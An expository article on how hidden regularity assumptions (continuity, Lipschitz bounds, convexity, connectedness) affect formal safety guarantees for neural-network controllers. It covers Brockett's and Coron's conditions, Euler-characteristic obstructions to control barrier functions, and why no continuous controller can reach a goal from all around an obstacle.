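# Hidden regularity assumptions in formal safety guarantees for learned controllers

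## Safe control, learned controllers and four regularity assumptions

A controller is a rule that turns measurements of a machine into commands for it. Thermostats, autopilots and warehouse robots all contain one. Engineers traditionally derived these rules from equations of motion. Over the past decade, many have instead trained neural networks, called learned controllers, by trial and error in simulation or by imitation of an expert. Nobody can tell from a network's weights whether it will keep a robot away from a wall, so researchers look for mathematical proofs that it will.

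These proofs usually rely on regularity assumptions, which are assumptions that something in the problem is well behaved, for example that a function has no jumps or that a set is in one piece. They often hold, and authors often state them briefly. But an assumption that looks like a formality can fail when a task forces every safe controller to jump from one action to another, as when a car must pass an obstacle in the middle of the road on the left or the right. The effect on the guarantee depends on which assumption fails and which mathematical object it describes.

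### Systems, controllers and safe sets

Control theory describes a machine by its state x, a list of numbers that determine how it will respond to any command. For a cart on a rail, the state is its position p and velocity v. The command is called the action u, which here is an acceleration. The machine without its controller is called the plant, and the equation x' = f(x, u) gives the rate of change x' of the state for each state and action. Much of the theory concerns control-affine plants, which have the form x' = f(x) + g(x)u, where f(x) is the drift and g(x)u is linear in the action.

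A controller is a function π that assigns an action u = π(x) to every measured state x. In reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error branch of machine learning, it is called a policy. Substituting it into the plant's equation gives the closed-loop system x' = f(x, π(x)), which has no free input and evolves by itself along a trajectory from any starting state. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) instead uses discrete steps, x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k), the most common form in research on learned controllers.

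The safe set is the set of states in which the system must stay. If the cart has a wall at p = 0, the safe set is p ≥ 0. A cart in this set may still be unable to avoid the wall. In *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, Kim (2026) gives the exact condition: with acceleration limited to u_max, a cart moving towards the wall can stop in time if and only if p ≥ v²/(2u_max). At 2 metres per second, with a maximum deceleration of 1 metre per second squared, the cart needs 2 metres to stop. If it is only 1 metre from the wall, it is still in the safe set but will hit the wall whatever the controller does. Proofs of safety therefore aim to establish forward invariance. A set is forward invariant if no trajectory that starts inside it ever leaves. A controller that brakes in time can make the set of states satisfying Kim's inequality forward invariant, but no controller can do that for the whole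 of p ≥ 0.

Most proofs use a certificate, a function whose inequalities imply the property in question, because it is impossible to follow every trajectory forever. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022) surveys the common kinds. A Lyapunov function, like energy, is lowest at the target and falls along every trajectory, so the system settles there. A barrier function h is nonnegative exactly on the safe set, and its inequality limits how fast h may fall as it nears zero, so that h never turns negative.

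### Why a neural network cannot jump

A standard network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by a matrix of weights, adds a constant vector and applies a fixed nonlinear function, the activation, to every entry. The most familiar activation, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. All of these operations are continuous, and a chain of continuous operations is continuous, so the network is continuous whatever weights training produces.

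The same reasoning limits how fast a network's output can change as its input changes. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its outputs never differ by more than L times the distance between the inputs. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) shows that when functions are chained, the Lipschitz constant of the whole chain is at most the product of their constants. ReLU has constant 1, and the sigmoid, an older S-shaped activation, has constant 1/4. For activations with constant at most 1, Schoellig and colleagues bound the whole network's Lipschitz constant by the product of its layers' spectral norms. A matrix's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector.

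Three layers, each with norm 2, give a Lipschitz constant of at most 8. Suppose such a network steers a car, with −1 for full left and +1 for full right. A state where it outputs −1 must be at least 2/8 = 0.25 units from a state where it outputs +1, and along any continuous path between them it outputs every command in between, including zero. Larger weights can shorten this minimum distance but can't reduce it to zero.

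All this assumes that the network outputs the action directly. *A Survey of Imitation Learning* (2023) attributes the difficulty imitation-trained networks have in switching decisively between behaviours to this design. *Implicit Behavioral Cloning* (2021) avoids the problem by using a network that scores pairs of observation and action, with the controller taking the action with the lowest score. The score varies continuously, but the lowest-scoring action can jump as the observation changes. A controller that picks the top-scoring action from a finite list can jump in the same way. But direct output is the popular design in safe reinforcement learning, and *Policy Bifurcation in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zou, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) points out that the field has implicitly assumed continuous policies.

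### Four assumptions and what proofs do with them

| Assumption | Meaning | Holds for | Fails for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuity of a function | Small enough changes of the input change the output as little as one likes | x² | the sign of x, which jumps at zero |
| Lipschitz continuity of a function | Outputs differ by at most L times the distance between inputs | 3x, with L = 3 | √x near zero, where the graph turns vertical |
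| Convexity of a set | The straight segment between any two points of the set stays in the set | a disc | a ring |
| Connectedness of a set | The set is in one piece | a ring | the numbers below −1 together with those above 1 |

Lipschitz continuity implies continuity, and convexity implies connectedness. Many theorems require only that a function be locally Lipschitz, meaning that some constant L works near each point. The function x² is locally Lipschitz, although no single L works on the whole real line. It is also a convex function, which means that the region above its graph is a convex set.

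Lipschitz continuity is used before any question of safety comes up, because a claim about where trajectories go presupposes that they exist, and preferably that there is only one from each starting state. The Picard–Lindelöf theorem guarantees both, at least for a short time, if the right-hand side of the closed-loop equation is locally Lipschitz. Continuity alone guarantees existence but not uniqueness. Mestres, Allibhoy and Cortés (2023), in *Regularity Properties of Optimization-Based Controllers*, recall the standard example x' = x^(1/3). Starting from zero, the state may stay there forever, move off immediately as (2t/3)^(3/2), or stay there for any length of time and then move off. If the safe set is x ≤ 0, some trajectories therefore leave it even though the velocity at its edge is zero.

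Much of the theory of invariance rests on Nagumo's theorem of 1942. If trajectories are unique and exist for all time, a closed set is forward invariant exactly when the velocity never points out of it. Proofs about learned controllers also need uniqueness. To establish it, *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (2025) includes a lemma that its safety filter, a module that corrects unsafe commands, is Lipschitz near any state where some action satisfies the safety condition with some margin.

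A computer can evaluate a certificate C at only finitely many points, but the Lipschitz constant also lets us extend these checks to a continuum of states. If C has Lipschitz constant L and a state is within a distance η of a checked point, then the values of C at the two points differ by at most Lη. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) uses this to bound a barrier certificate over a whole region in which every state is within η of a checked point. For example, if L = 5 and η = 0.01, a certificate that is at least 0.05 at every checked point is nonnegative throughout the region.

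The number of points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. A spacing of 0.01 takes about a hundred points for one variable and about 10¹² for six. *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) reports the same exponential growth for its own bound. Some plants are also monotone, which means that a state that starts higher than another in every coordinate stays higher. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) uses this property to replace the continuum of states with finitely many extreme points of boxes that cover it.

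Convexity helps a controller choose among the safe actions at a given state. A common rule is to take the safe action closest to the one that another controller proposed. If the set of safe actions is convex, closed and nonempty, exactly one action is closest, so the rule defines a function. Without convexity, two safe actions may be equally close, and then, as Mestres and colleagues note, the usual notions of a controller's regularity are no longer well defined. Convexity also makes any weighted average of two safe actions safe, so a continuous controller can move gradually from one to the other.

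Connectedness matters when the safety condition is unknown and the learner must discover it by experiment. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) tunes parameters this way, trying only those it can show to be safe. In simplified form, if a tested setting has a safety margin of 3, and the margin changes by at most 2 per unit of distance, then every setting within 1.5 units is also safe. The learner tests settings in that neighbourhood and extends the safe region step by step, so it cannot cross a gap of unsafe settings wider than a step.

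### Which object has to be regular

An assumption of Lipschitz continuity must specify which object is Lipschitz, and there are five candidates. Dawson and colleagues assume that the plant is locally Lipschitz in state and action, the certificate is continuously differentiable, and the controller is Lipschitz. They also need the set of available actions to be convex so that a controller computed from the certificate is Lipschitz. In safe exploration, the object is the unknown function under study, typically the safety margin as a function of the settings.

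The regularity of one object does not guarantee the regularity of another that depends on it. A smooth plant with a discontinuous controller generally produces a discontinuous closed-loop system. A subtler case is an optimization problem that Stephen Robinson published in 1982 and that Mestres and colleagues revisit. Its objective and constraints are smooth, the objective is strongly convex, and at every state some action satisfies all constraints strictly. Yet the optimal action is continuous but not locally Lipschitz in the state.

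A proof may need fewer assumptions than it seems to. Bounding a certificate's value over a region requires only the certificate's Lipschitz constant, because the controller does not appear in the formula. The controller does matter for showing that the certificate behaves well from one step to the next, because the next state depends on the action. If the controller is discontinuous, the closed-loop map may have no Lipschitz constant for the grid argument to use.

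### Four things that can happen to a guarantee

If a theorem's hypothesis fails, the theorem is still true, but a safety guarantee based on it for an actual controller and plant may not hold. Kim describes a recurring pattern in which authors assume the hypotheses instead of verifying them. The guarantee then amounts to saying that the system is safe because a controller exists that keeps it safe. It does not indicate which of four possible outcomes follows if the assumption is wrong.

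The guarantee may be false. Mestres and colleagues construct an example from Robinson's problem. The state has two coordinates, and the safe set is x₂ ≤ 0. The first coordinate grows at rate 1/2, and one component of Robinson's optimal action drives the second. The velocity satisfies the condition in Nagumo's theorem everywhere in the safe set, but two trajectories start from the origin. Along one, x₂ stays at zero. Along the other, x₂ = t²/8, which is outside the safe set for all t > 0. An engineer who checked the velocity condition but did not check that solutions are unique would have certified this system as safe.

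The guarantee may be true but empty, because no controller meets its hypotheses. Sontag's *Stability and Stabilization* gives an example with a single state variable that the controller must drive to zero. For states up to 1, the only actions that work lie in an interval around −1. From 2 upwards, they lie in an interval around +1. Between 1 and 2, both intervals are available, with a gap between them that contains the action 0. A good action therefore exists at every nonzero state, and a controller that switches from −1 to +1 at x = 1.5 drives the state to zero. A continuous controller would have to cross the gap, where the state moves away from zero. Any theorem that begins "let π be a continuous controller that satisfies the condition at every nonzero state" is therefore correct here, but no such controller exists. Brockett's theorem rules out continuous controllers that bring a wheeled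 cart to rest at a chosen point, which makes such guarantees empty for a large class of vehicles too.

A guarantee may also hold for fewer states or settings than one would like. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that the set of safe policies can fall into separate pieces, some of which safe updates from the initial policies cannot reach. Its theorem therefore guarantees a nearly optimal policy only within the reachable piece, and the best safe policy may lie in another. The number of pieces depends partly on the required safety margin, since a smaller margin can merge pieces that a larger one keeps apart.

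Finally, the guarantee may be unaffected, because the proof doesn't use the assumption or needs only a weaker one. This is clearest in discrete time, where the barrier condition in Schoellig and colleagues requires h(x_{k+1}) ≥ h(x_k) − α(h(x_k)), where α is an increasing function with α(r) ≤ r. If h(x_k) is nonnegative, the right-hand side is nonnegative, and so is h(x_{k+1}). This holds whether or not the rule that chose the action was continuous. Uniqueness doesn't need a proof either, because the plant's equation gives the next state directly.

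Such cases also occur in continuous time. Suppose a point drifts to the right at speed 1, the safe set is x ≤ 0, and the controller does nothing until x = 0, where it applies −1. The control jumps from 0 to −1, and the point stops at the edge of the safe set. Mestres and colleagues cite theorems for this whole family, known as projected dynamical systems, which show that if the safe set is convex, solutions exist in a suitably generalized sense and are unique, and the set is forward invariant.

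Replacing a regularity assumption can sometimes save a proof. *Convergence of Neural Network Policies for Risk--Reward Optimization* (2026) treats problems with actions such as withdrawing and allocating money, where the optimal rule often jumps at a threshold. Instead of assuming that the rule is continuous everywhere, its convergence proof assumes that, under the optimal rule, the state has zero probability of being exactly at a jump when the controller acts. This assumption fails for a system whose optimal rule steers it onto the threshold and holds it there.

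## Tests that rule out continuous stabilizing or safe controllers

If no continuous controller can do a task, a guarantee about continuous controllers for that task applies to no controller at all. Failed training does not prove that no such controller exists, because the network may be too small or need more data. In 1983 the control theorist Roger Brockett found a test that can sometimes rule one out before training. The test uses only the plant's equation, so if the plant fails it, no network with continuous output will work. Later researchers extended the test from reaching a point to staying in a safe set, and then to control barrier functions.

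### Brockett's condition

A controller for the plant x' = f(x, u), with the target state at the origin, makes the origin asymptotically stable if trajectories that start near it stay near it and converge to it. By Brockett's theorem, if a continuous controller with unique trajectories does this, then there is some r > 0 such that every velocity vector z shorter than r equals f(x, u) for some state x and action u. Rifford's *The Stabilization Problem* gives a local form of the condition, which requires that for any neighbourhood of the origin, however small, the states in it are enough to produce every velocity up to some length.

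Brockett proved this for continuously differentiable controllers, and Zabczyk extended it in 1989 to continuous ones with unique trajectories. *Necessary Conditions for Feedback Stabilization and Safety* (Kvalheim and Koditschek, 2021) credits Orsi, Praly and Mareels (2003) with removing the uniqueness requirement.

The standard example is the nonholonomic integrator, which has three state variables and two actions:

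x₁' = u₁, x₂' = u₂, x₃' = x₁u₂ − x₂u₁.

No state and action give the velocity (0, 0, ε) with ε ≠ 0. Matching the first two entries requires u₁ = u₂ = 0, which makes x₃' zero too. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, Brockett's condition fails, so no continuous controller with unique trajectories stabilizes the origin.

Yet this plant can move from any state to any other. The variable x₃ grows at twice the rate at which the point (x₁, x₂) sweeps out area around the origin. Driving that point once anticlockwise around a circle of radius 0.1 returns x₁ and x₂ to their starting values and raises x₃ by 2π × 0.01, or about 0.063. The integrator is a counterexample to the conjecture that a reasonable form of local controllability is enough for a stabilizing controller to exist. Kvalheim and Koditschek recall that researchers often made this conjecture before Brockett's paper.

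Wheeled vehicles fail the test for a similar reason. The kinematic unicycle, a common model of a cart with two driven wheels, has position (x, y), heading θ, forward speed u and turning rate v, with x' = u cos θ, y' = u sin θ and θ' = v. The cart can't slide sideways, so at headings near zero no action gives the velocity (0, ε, 0), and the local form of the condition fails. Rifford notes that it also fails for every driftless plant, x' = u₁f₁(x) + … + u_m f_m(x), that has fewer actions than state variables and whose fields f₁, …, f_m point in independent directions at the target.

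### Passing the test is not enough

Brockett's condition is necessary but not sufficient. Rifford discusses a plant in the plane with one action u between −1 and 1:

x' = u(x² − y²), y' = 2uxy.

The plant's state, written as a complex number z = x + iy, has velocity uz², where u is the action. Every complex number has a square root, so with u = 1 the plant can produce every small velocity and passes the test. But a state off the x-axis can move only along the circle that passes through it and the origin and has its centre on the y-axis. The action sets the speed and direction of travel. Close to the origin, the controller must push the state back along the short arc, because otherwise the state would first travel all the way round the circle. This requires a negative u to the right of the origin and a positive u to the left. A continuous u must therefore be zero somewhere along the rest of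 the circle, and a state at that point stays there and never reaches the origin. A controller that jumps at the point of each circle farthest from the origin avoids this.

Jean-Michel Coron published a stronger condition in 1990 that detects this case. For a plant in the plane, consider closed paths of state-action pairs with nonzero velocity. Along each path, the velocity vector turns around zero a whole number of times. Coron's condition requires that adding and subtracting these numbers can produce every integer. For the velocity uz², the vector turns twice each time z goes once around the origin, whichever sign u has, so all the numbers are even and the condition fails. For n ≥ 2 state variables, the condition is f_*(H_{n−1}(Σ)) = H_{n−1}(ℝⁿ∖{0}), where Σ is the set of state-action pairs with nonzero velocity. The homology group H_{n−1} records how closed (n−1)-dimensional surfaces can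 wrap around a hole, and f_* is the map that f induces between these groups. Kvalheim (2023) points out in *Relationships Between Necessary Conditions for Feedback Stabilizability* that any plant that passes Coron's test also passes Brockett's, although Brockett's can be easier to check.

Coron's condition is not sufficient either, so both tests are informative only when a plant fails them. *A Refinement in Čech Cohomology of Coron's Necessary Condition* (Christopherson and Jafari, 2026) repeats Coron's counterexample, x₁' = x₃²(x₁ − x₂), x₂' = x₃²(x₂ − x₃), x₃' = u. A simpler counterexample is x' = x, where the action has no effect and every trajectory that starts away from the origin moves farther from it. This plant passes both tests because it produces every small velocity and its velocity turns exactly once when the state circles the origin.

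Both conditions concern behaviour near the target, but the state space as a whole can also rule out a continuous stabilizing controller. *Topological Obstructions to Stability and Stabilization* (Jongeneel and Moulay) illustrates this with a point on a circle, such as a vehicle's heading, which a controller should turn to one chosen angle from any starting angle. Near the chosen angle, the velocity must point towards it from both sides. The direction of turning must therefore reverse somewhere else on the circle, and a continuous velocity is zero where it reverses, so there is a second resting angle. An inverted pendulum has the same problem, whatever its friction and inertia. The paper warns people who optimize controllers numerically that the space of continuous functions may seem rich enough but need not contain a controller that works.

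### The Euler characteristic and the four-step argument

The extension from points to safe sets depends on the shape of the set. The Euler characteristic χ summarizes that shape in one integer. To compute it, cut the set into vertices, edges, faces and solid pieces, and take

χ = vertices − edges + faces − solid pieces.

A disc deforms into a triangle, which has 3 vertices, 3 edges and 1 face, so χ = 3 − 3 + 1 = 1. A ring deforms into a square with a square hole. Joining the inner corners to the outer ones gives 8 vertices, 12 edges and 4 faces, so χ = 8 − 12 + 4 = 0. A disc with n holes has χ = 1 − n. A solid ball has χ = 1, the surface of a sphere has χ = 2, and a circle or a solid doughnut has χ = 0. χ is the same however the set is divided.

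The Poincaré–Hopf theorem connects this number with vector fields, which assign a velocity to every state, as a closed-loop system does. If a region is closed and bounded, has a smooth boundary and has χ ≠ 0, then every continuous vector field that points inward along the whole boundary is zero somewhere in the region. On an interval this is the intermediate value theorem, since the velocity is positive at the left end and negative at the right end, so it must be zero somewhere in between. On a ring, however, a flow can circulate forever while drifting slightly away from both edges, so its velocity is never zero. Kvalheim and Koditschek also cite the converse, that whenever χ = 0, some continuous vector field points inward along the whole boundary and is zero nowhere.

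Safe controllers often let the state slide along the boundary. *Topological Obstructions to the Existence of Control Barrier Functions* (de Sa and Ames, 2026) handles this case by adding a small inward-pointing field to the closed-loop velocity, finding a zero of the sum, and letting the added field shrink. Because the region is closed and bounded, the zeros accumulate at some state in the region, where the original velocity is zero.

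Brockett, Kvalheim and Koditschek, and de Sa and Ames all use an argument that follows from this fact. Let C be a closed and bounded safe set with smooth boundary and χ(C) ≠ 0.

1. Suppose that some continuous controller keeps the state in C. The closed-loop velocity F then points inward or along the boundary at every boundary state.
2. Choose a continuous vector field Z, here called the test field, such that F − Z still points inward or along the boundary.
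3. By the Poincaré–Hopf theorem, F − Z is zero at some state in C.
4. At that state the closed-loop velocity equals Z, so some action makes the plant move with exactly that velocity.

The conclusion no longer involves the controller. If no action at any state in C makes the plant produce Z, then the controller assumed in the first step does not exist.

Brockett's theorem is the special case in which C is a small region around the target where a Lyapunov function lies below some level, so χ(C) = 1, and Z is a small constant vector. Its proof must first show that this function exists, and that step relies on trajectories being unique. A barrier function defines the region directly, so de Sa and Ames don't need uniqueness.

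### From points to sets, and from stability to safety

Kvalheim and Koditschek replace the target point with any closed and bounded set A with χ(A) ≠ 0. If a continuous controller with unique trajectories makes A asymptotically stable, then in every neighbourhood of A the plant can match every sufficiently small test field at some state. The test field may vary from state to state, so the test is stronger than Brockett's even for a single point. Their example, x' = x² − y², y' = 4xy², has no action and produces every small constant velocity. However, it cannot match the varying field (ε, −εx) with ε > 0, because 4xy² = −εx requires x = 0, and then −y² = ε has no real solution.

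For the nonholonomic integrator, the vertical field (0, 0, ε) rules out every target set with χ ≠ 0. A circle has χ = 0, and a continuous controller can stabilize one. The controller moves the point (x₁, x₂) towards the circle of radius ρ around the origin while turning it around the origin at the rate −x₃. Then x₃' = −r²x₃, where r is the distance of (x₁, x₂) from the origin, so x₃ decays and the state settles on the circle. This can bring the state within any distance ρ of the origin, but close to the circle x₃ decays only at the rate ρ², so halving ρ makes that decay four times slower.

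Some plants can be stabilized by a controller that jumps only at the target. For x' = u with u restricted to −1 and 1, applying −1 to the right of zero and 1 to the left brings the state to rest at zero. In *On necessary conditions for feedback stabilizability*, Jongeneel, Scolamiero and Johansson (2026) derive a test for controllers that may jump only on the target set. If that set has Euler characteristic χ ≠ 0, the plant must be able to move in every direction, at some speed, from states near the set. The nonholonomic integrator cannot move in the direction (0, 0, 1) from any state, so it fails this test too, and a discontinuous controller that stabilizes its origin must also jump at states away from the origin.

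Kvalheim and Koditschek define safety more strictly than forward invariance, requiring every trajectory that starts in the safe set, including on its boundary, to be in the interior at all later times. A bounded set with this property contains an asymptotically stable set with the same Euler characteristic χ, so the stability test also applies to safety. If χ ≠ 0, the plant must be able to match every sufficiently small test field somewhere in the safe set.

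Their example is a unicycle robot that films an experiment at the origin. It must keep the origin within its camera's 180-degree field of view, stay between a minimum and a maximum distance from it, and avoid n obstacles. To find χ, they deform the safe set by turning the robot on the spot until it faces the origin. This leaves a ring with n holes, so χ = −n. Slow sideways motion is a test field that the robot can't produce. So with one or more obstacles, no continuous controller with unique trajectories makes the set safe in their sense. Without obstacles, χ = 0 and the theorem is inconclusive.

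### Three theorems for control barrier functions

De Sa and Ames apply the argument to control barrier functions. In continuous time, a controller satisfies the barrier condition if h changes along trajectories at a rate of at least −α(h), where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Therefore, h must not decrease at the boundary of the safe set C. Their three theorems differ in where this inequality holds and whether it is strict. All three assume that C is closed and bounded with χ(C) ≠ 0, and that the closed-loop velocity is continuous.

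| What the controller satisfies | Test fields Z | What the plant must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| rate of h ≥ −α(h) on C | all continuous fields, of any size, along which h does not rise at the boundary | produce Z at some state in C |
| rate of h ≥ −α(h) on C and on a neighbourhood of it | all sufficiently small continuous fields | produce Z at some state in C or as close to C as one likes |
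| rate of h > −α(h) on C | all sufficiently small continuous fields | produce Z at some state in C |

The condition in the second row also applies outside C, where h is negative and −α(h) is positive, so the controller must drive the state back whenever something has pushed it out. The proof uses this to enlarge C slightly without changing its shape, so that the velocity points strictly inward on the new boundary. Subtracting a small enough test field leaves it pointing inward. In the third row, the velocity already points strictly inward on the boundary of C.

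A corollary removes the controller from the hypotheses. If a continuous plant is control-affine and its actions are unrestricted, then for every strict CBF there is a smooth controller that satisfies the strict inequality. A test field that such a plant cannot produce therefore rules out the strict CBF itself.

De Sa and Ames apply this to a satellite that can rotate at commanded rates about two of its body axes but not about the third. Its state is its orientation, a rotation matrix R, and the plant is R' = u₁Rê₁ + u₂Rê₂, where Rê₁ and Rê₂ are the velocities of unit-rate rotation about the first and second axes. The satellite can reach every orientation by combining the two rotations. Suppose the safe set consists of all orientations within 20 degrees of a reference orientation, which is a solid ball with χ = 1. Let the test field be a rotation about the third axis at a small rate ε. The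 three rotations are independent directions at every orientation, so no u₁ and u₂ produce the test field. This safe set therefore has no strict CBF. It also cannot have both a CBF on a neighbourhood and a continuous controller that satisfies the inequality there. The same holds for every other safe set of this satellite with a smooth boundary and χ ≠ 0.

Kvalheim and Koditschek reach a similar conclusion for a more realistic satellite model, which includes angular velocity in the state and is controlled by two torques. To match their test field, the satellite would need zero angular velocity while having an angular acceleration in a direction that the two torques cannot produce.

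### What standing still changes

The first satellite, however, has a trivially safe controller. If u₁ and u₂ are always zero, the satellite never moves, so it never leaves the safe set. This controller is continuous and satisfies the non-strict inequality on C for every CBF.

The first theorem in the table is consistent with this, because it cannot rule out a driftless plant. Every test field it allows points outward or along the boundary. The reversed field then points inward or along the boundary, so it vanishes somewhere in C. The original field vanishes at the same state, where the plant can match it by standing still. The same caution applies to the camera robot, which is safe as long as it stays parked. For driftless plants, the obstruction applies to strict safety and to recovery from outside the set, but not to forward invariance alone.

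The integrator shows how a strict barrier condition can fail. Let the safe set be the unit ball, with h = 1 − x₁² − x₂² − x₃². At the north pole (0, 0, 1), the available velocities are (u₁, u₂, 0), all tangent to the sphere, so the rate of change of h is zero whatever the action. The strict inequality requires a positive rate there. At (0, 0, 1.1), just outside the ball, the rate is still zero, but even the non-strict inequality requires h to rise. No action satisfies the required inequality at either state, so allowing a discontinuous controller doesn't help. For control-affine plants with unrestricted actions, then, a strict barrier condition never forces a controller to be discontinuous, because either some smooth controller satisfies the condition or every action violates it at some state. In another example in the same paper, all actions must have length one, and this restriction prevents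 the controller from being continuous.

Strictness matters in practice because real plants are never exactly driftless. Adding a nonzero constant disturbance ε to the integrator gives x₃' = x₁u₂ − x₂u₁ + ε, and then no action makes the plant stand still at any state. The first theorem, with Z = 0, requires a state in C at which some action gives zero velocity. So no continuous controller keeps the disturbed plant in any closed and bounded set with smooth boundary and χ ≠ 0, however small ε is, even though the undisturbed plant can stay in such a set by remaining at rest.

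Choosing Z = 0 also gives the simplest test for plants with drift, in this case a test for invariance alone. An aircraft that flies at constant speed and can only steer follows x' = cos θ, y' = sin θ, θ' = u. Because it never stands still, it cannot have a continuous safe controller for any such set with χ ≠ 0. It can still circle a point indefinitely, because the states near a circular flight path, with position and heading taken together, form a solid doughnut, which has χ = 0.

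### When the Euler characteristic is zero

When χ = 0, the third step of the argument fails because a velocity field can point inward along the whole boundary without vanishing anywhere. The tests above that require χ ≠ 0 are then inconclusive. A planar disc with one hole has χ = 0, but a disc with no hole or two holes does not.

In such a case, a safe controller may or may not exist, and the integrator gives an example of each. Suppose the safe set is a solid doughnut lying flat around the circle of radius ρ in the plane x₃ = 0. The controller that stabilizes this circle also makes the doughnut strictly safe, because the squared distance to the circle, (r − ρ)² + x₃², changes at the rate −2(r − ρ)² − 2r²x₃², which is negative everywhere on the surface. If the doughnut instead stands on edge, centred at the origin, its highest point lies on the x₃-axis, where the plant can move only horizontally.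 No action there points into the set, so no strict CBF exists. The two sets have the same shape and the same χ, and differ only in their position relative to the plant's directions of motion.

Sets with χ = 0 are common in robotics because a robot's state often includes its heading. The Euler characteristic of a product of two sets is the product of their Euler characteristics, and a circle has χ = 0. If a unicycle must stay in some region but may face any direction, its safe set is that region times a circle, so χ = 0 no matter how many obstacles the region contains. The theorem applied to the camera robot only because the robot's field of view restricted its heading.

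*Obstructions to Asymptotic Stabilization* (Kvalheim, 2022) gives a test for stability that can work when χ = 0. If two vector fields both make the same set A asymptotically stable, then near A but outside it, one can continuously deform the first field into the second without creating a zero. The test compares the velocities a plant can produce with a field known to stabilize A. The paper's example is a plant on a Möbius band whose target is the central circle. Along a curve close to that circle, the direction in which the plant can move makes two full turns relative to a frame in which the direction of a known stabilizing field makes none. A continuous deformation without zeros cannot change the number of turns, so no continuous controller with unique trajectories stabilizes the circle. The test cannot distinguish between two fields that run in the same direction around a periodic orbit,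 even if one attracts nearby states and the other repels them.

None of these tests rules out a continuous controller for a point robot that can move in the plane with any velocity, because such a robot can match every test field. But no continuous controller can make this robot both avoid an obstacle and reach a goal from all around that obstacle.

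## Reaching a goal around an obstacle

In a reach-avoid task, the system must reach a goal without entering an unsafe region on the way. For a point robot that can move in the plane with any velocity, the obstruction to a continuous controller comes from the shape of the free space.

### Why no basin of attraction surrounds an obstacle

Suppose the robot's goal is a point in the plane outside a round obstacle. Suppose also a Lipschitz controller makes the goal asymptotically stable and brings the robot there from every free position without a collision. One copy of the robot starts at each point of a loop around the obstacle, and all the copies follow the controller.

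1. A robot's position at time t depends continuously on where it started, so the copies still form a closed loop at every later time.
2. Every copy eventually enters a small obstacle-free disc around the goal and stays there. Because the loop is closed and bounded, there is a single time T by which all of them have arrived.
3. At the start, the loop winds around the obstacle once. At time T it lies inside the disc and winds around the obstacle zero times.
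4. The winding number of a moving loop can change only if the loop crosses the obstacle. Some copy must therefore have hit it, which contradicts the assumption.

The general version concerns the basin of attraction, the set of starting states from which the system converges to the target. Sontag takes this result from a theorem of Milnor's, which implies that the basin of an asymptotically stable point has the same shape as Euclidean space. Such a set is contractible, meaning it can shrink continuously to a point within itself. The free space around a bounded obstacle is not contractible, so it can't be a basin. Sontag's example is a dog that wants to reach a motionless cat behind a rectangular obstacle. Somewhere in the plane, the dog's choice between going around to the left and to the right must change abruptly.

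The theorem also covers obstacles that a robot can pass in more than two ways. A drone can fly over, under or around a ball, and any loop around the ball can slip off it. But a closed surface that encloses the ball can't shrink to a point without passing through the ball, so the free space is still not contractible.

The theorem still allows a continuous controller that reaches the goal from every start except those on a ray running from the back of the obstacle to infinity. This is because the free plane becomes contractible once that ray is removed.

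### Certificates that combine safety and arrival

Control theorists tried to combine Lyapunov functions, which certify that a system reaches its goal, with barrier functions, which certify that it stays safe. A control Lyapunov-barrier function W is positive on the unsafe set and grows without bound far from the goal. At every safe state except the goal, some action decreases W. For control-affine plants, Sontag's formula turns W into a continuous controller, provided that small actions are enough to decrease W near the goal. This controller would reach the goal from every safe state, which is impossible by the basin argument when the unsafe set is bounded. In *On (the existence of) Control Lyapunov Barrier Functions*, Braun and Kellett proved that such a W can exist only if the unsafe set is unbounded. Their proof starts trajectories from a level curve of W that encloses both the obstacle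 and the goal. Some trajectories pass the obstacle on the left and others on the right, and one between them never converges to the goal.

W is shaped like a bowl with its lowest point at the goal and a hill on the obstacle. On the side of the hill away from the goal, the ground slopes down towards the goal until the hill begins to rise. At some point between the descent and the rise, the slope is zero and no action lowers W.

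Braun and Kellett computed two examples for the plant x' = −x + u in the plane, with the goal at the origin. In the first, the obstacle is a rounded square centred at (2, 2), with a corner pointing directly away from the goal. W has a saddle behind that corner, and robots that start on the diagonal beyond it converge to the saddle. In the second, the obstacle is centred at (2, 0), so a nearly flat side faces away from the goal. W then has a local minimum behind the obstacle, which traps robots that start near the axis as well as on it. These starts cover an area, so one can't dismiss them as a set of probability zero. The paper that introduced these functions had reported success from every safe start in two examples with bounded obstacles, but Braun and Kellett point out that its plots leave out the trajectory that fails.

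Mestres and Cortés (2024) show in *Converse Theorems for Certificates of Safety and Stability* that a single bounded piece of the unsafe set is enough to cause the problem. A pillar in a walled room is such a piece, even though the unsafe region beyond the walls is unbounded. Their result also covers designs that keep the two certificates separate. It rules out a strictly compatible pair, meaning a Lyapunov function and a barrier function such that, at every safe state except the goal, some action satisfies both inequalities strictly. A pair that is compatible but not strictly compatible may still exist, but no locally Lipschitz controller can use it to reach the goal from every safe state.

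A controller can exist even when a combined certificate does not. Mestres and Cortés also prove that no Lyapunov-barrier function exists for any unbounded safe set other than the whole space. Yet if the only obstacle is a straight, infinitely long wall, a robot on the same side as its goal can drive straight there, and this rule is continuous and safe. No certificate exists in this case because its level sets must be bounded, and the boundary of this safe set is an infinite line.

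### A vehicle that cannot stop

The basin argument shows that the controller fails from at least one starting point, but not whether it hits the obstacle or just fails to reach the goal. If the vehicle can't stop, the failure is a collision, and one can calculate how many starting points lead to it.

Suppose a vehicle drives forward at speed 1 towards a wall at distance d = 1.5. The wall extends from y = −1 to y = 1, where y is the lateral position, positive to the left. The controller sets the lateral speed y' = π(x, y), which is at most 1 in either direction. The vehicle reaches the wall at time 1.5 and crashes if y is then strictly between −1 and 1.

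From y = 0, full lateral speed takes the vehicle to y = 1.5 or y = −1.5, half a unit beyond the obstacle's edge on either side. But a vehicle that starts above 0.5 can't reach the right edge in time and must pass on the left, and one that starts below −0.5 must likewise pass on the right. The rule "full left if y ≥ 0, otherwise full right" is safe from every start but discontinuous at y = 0.

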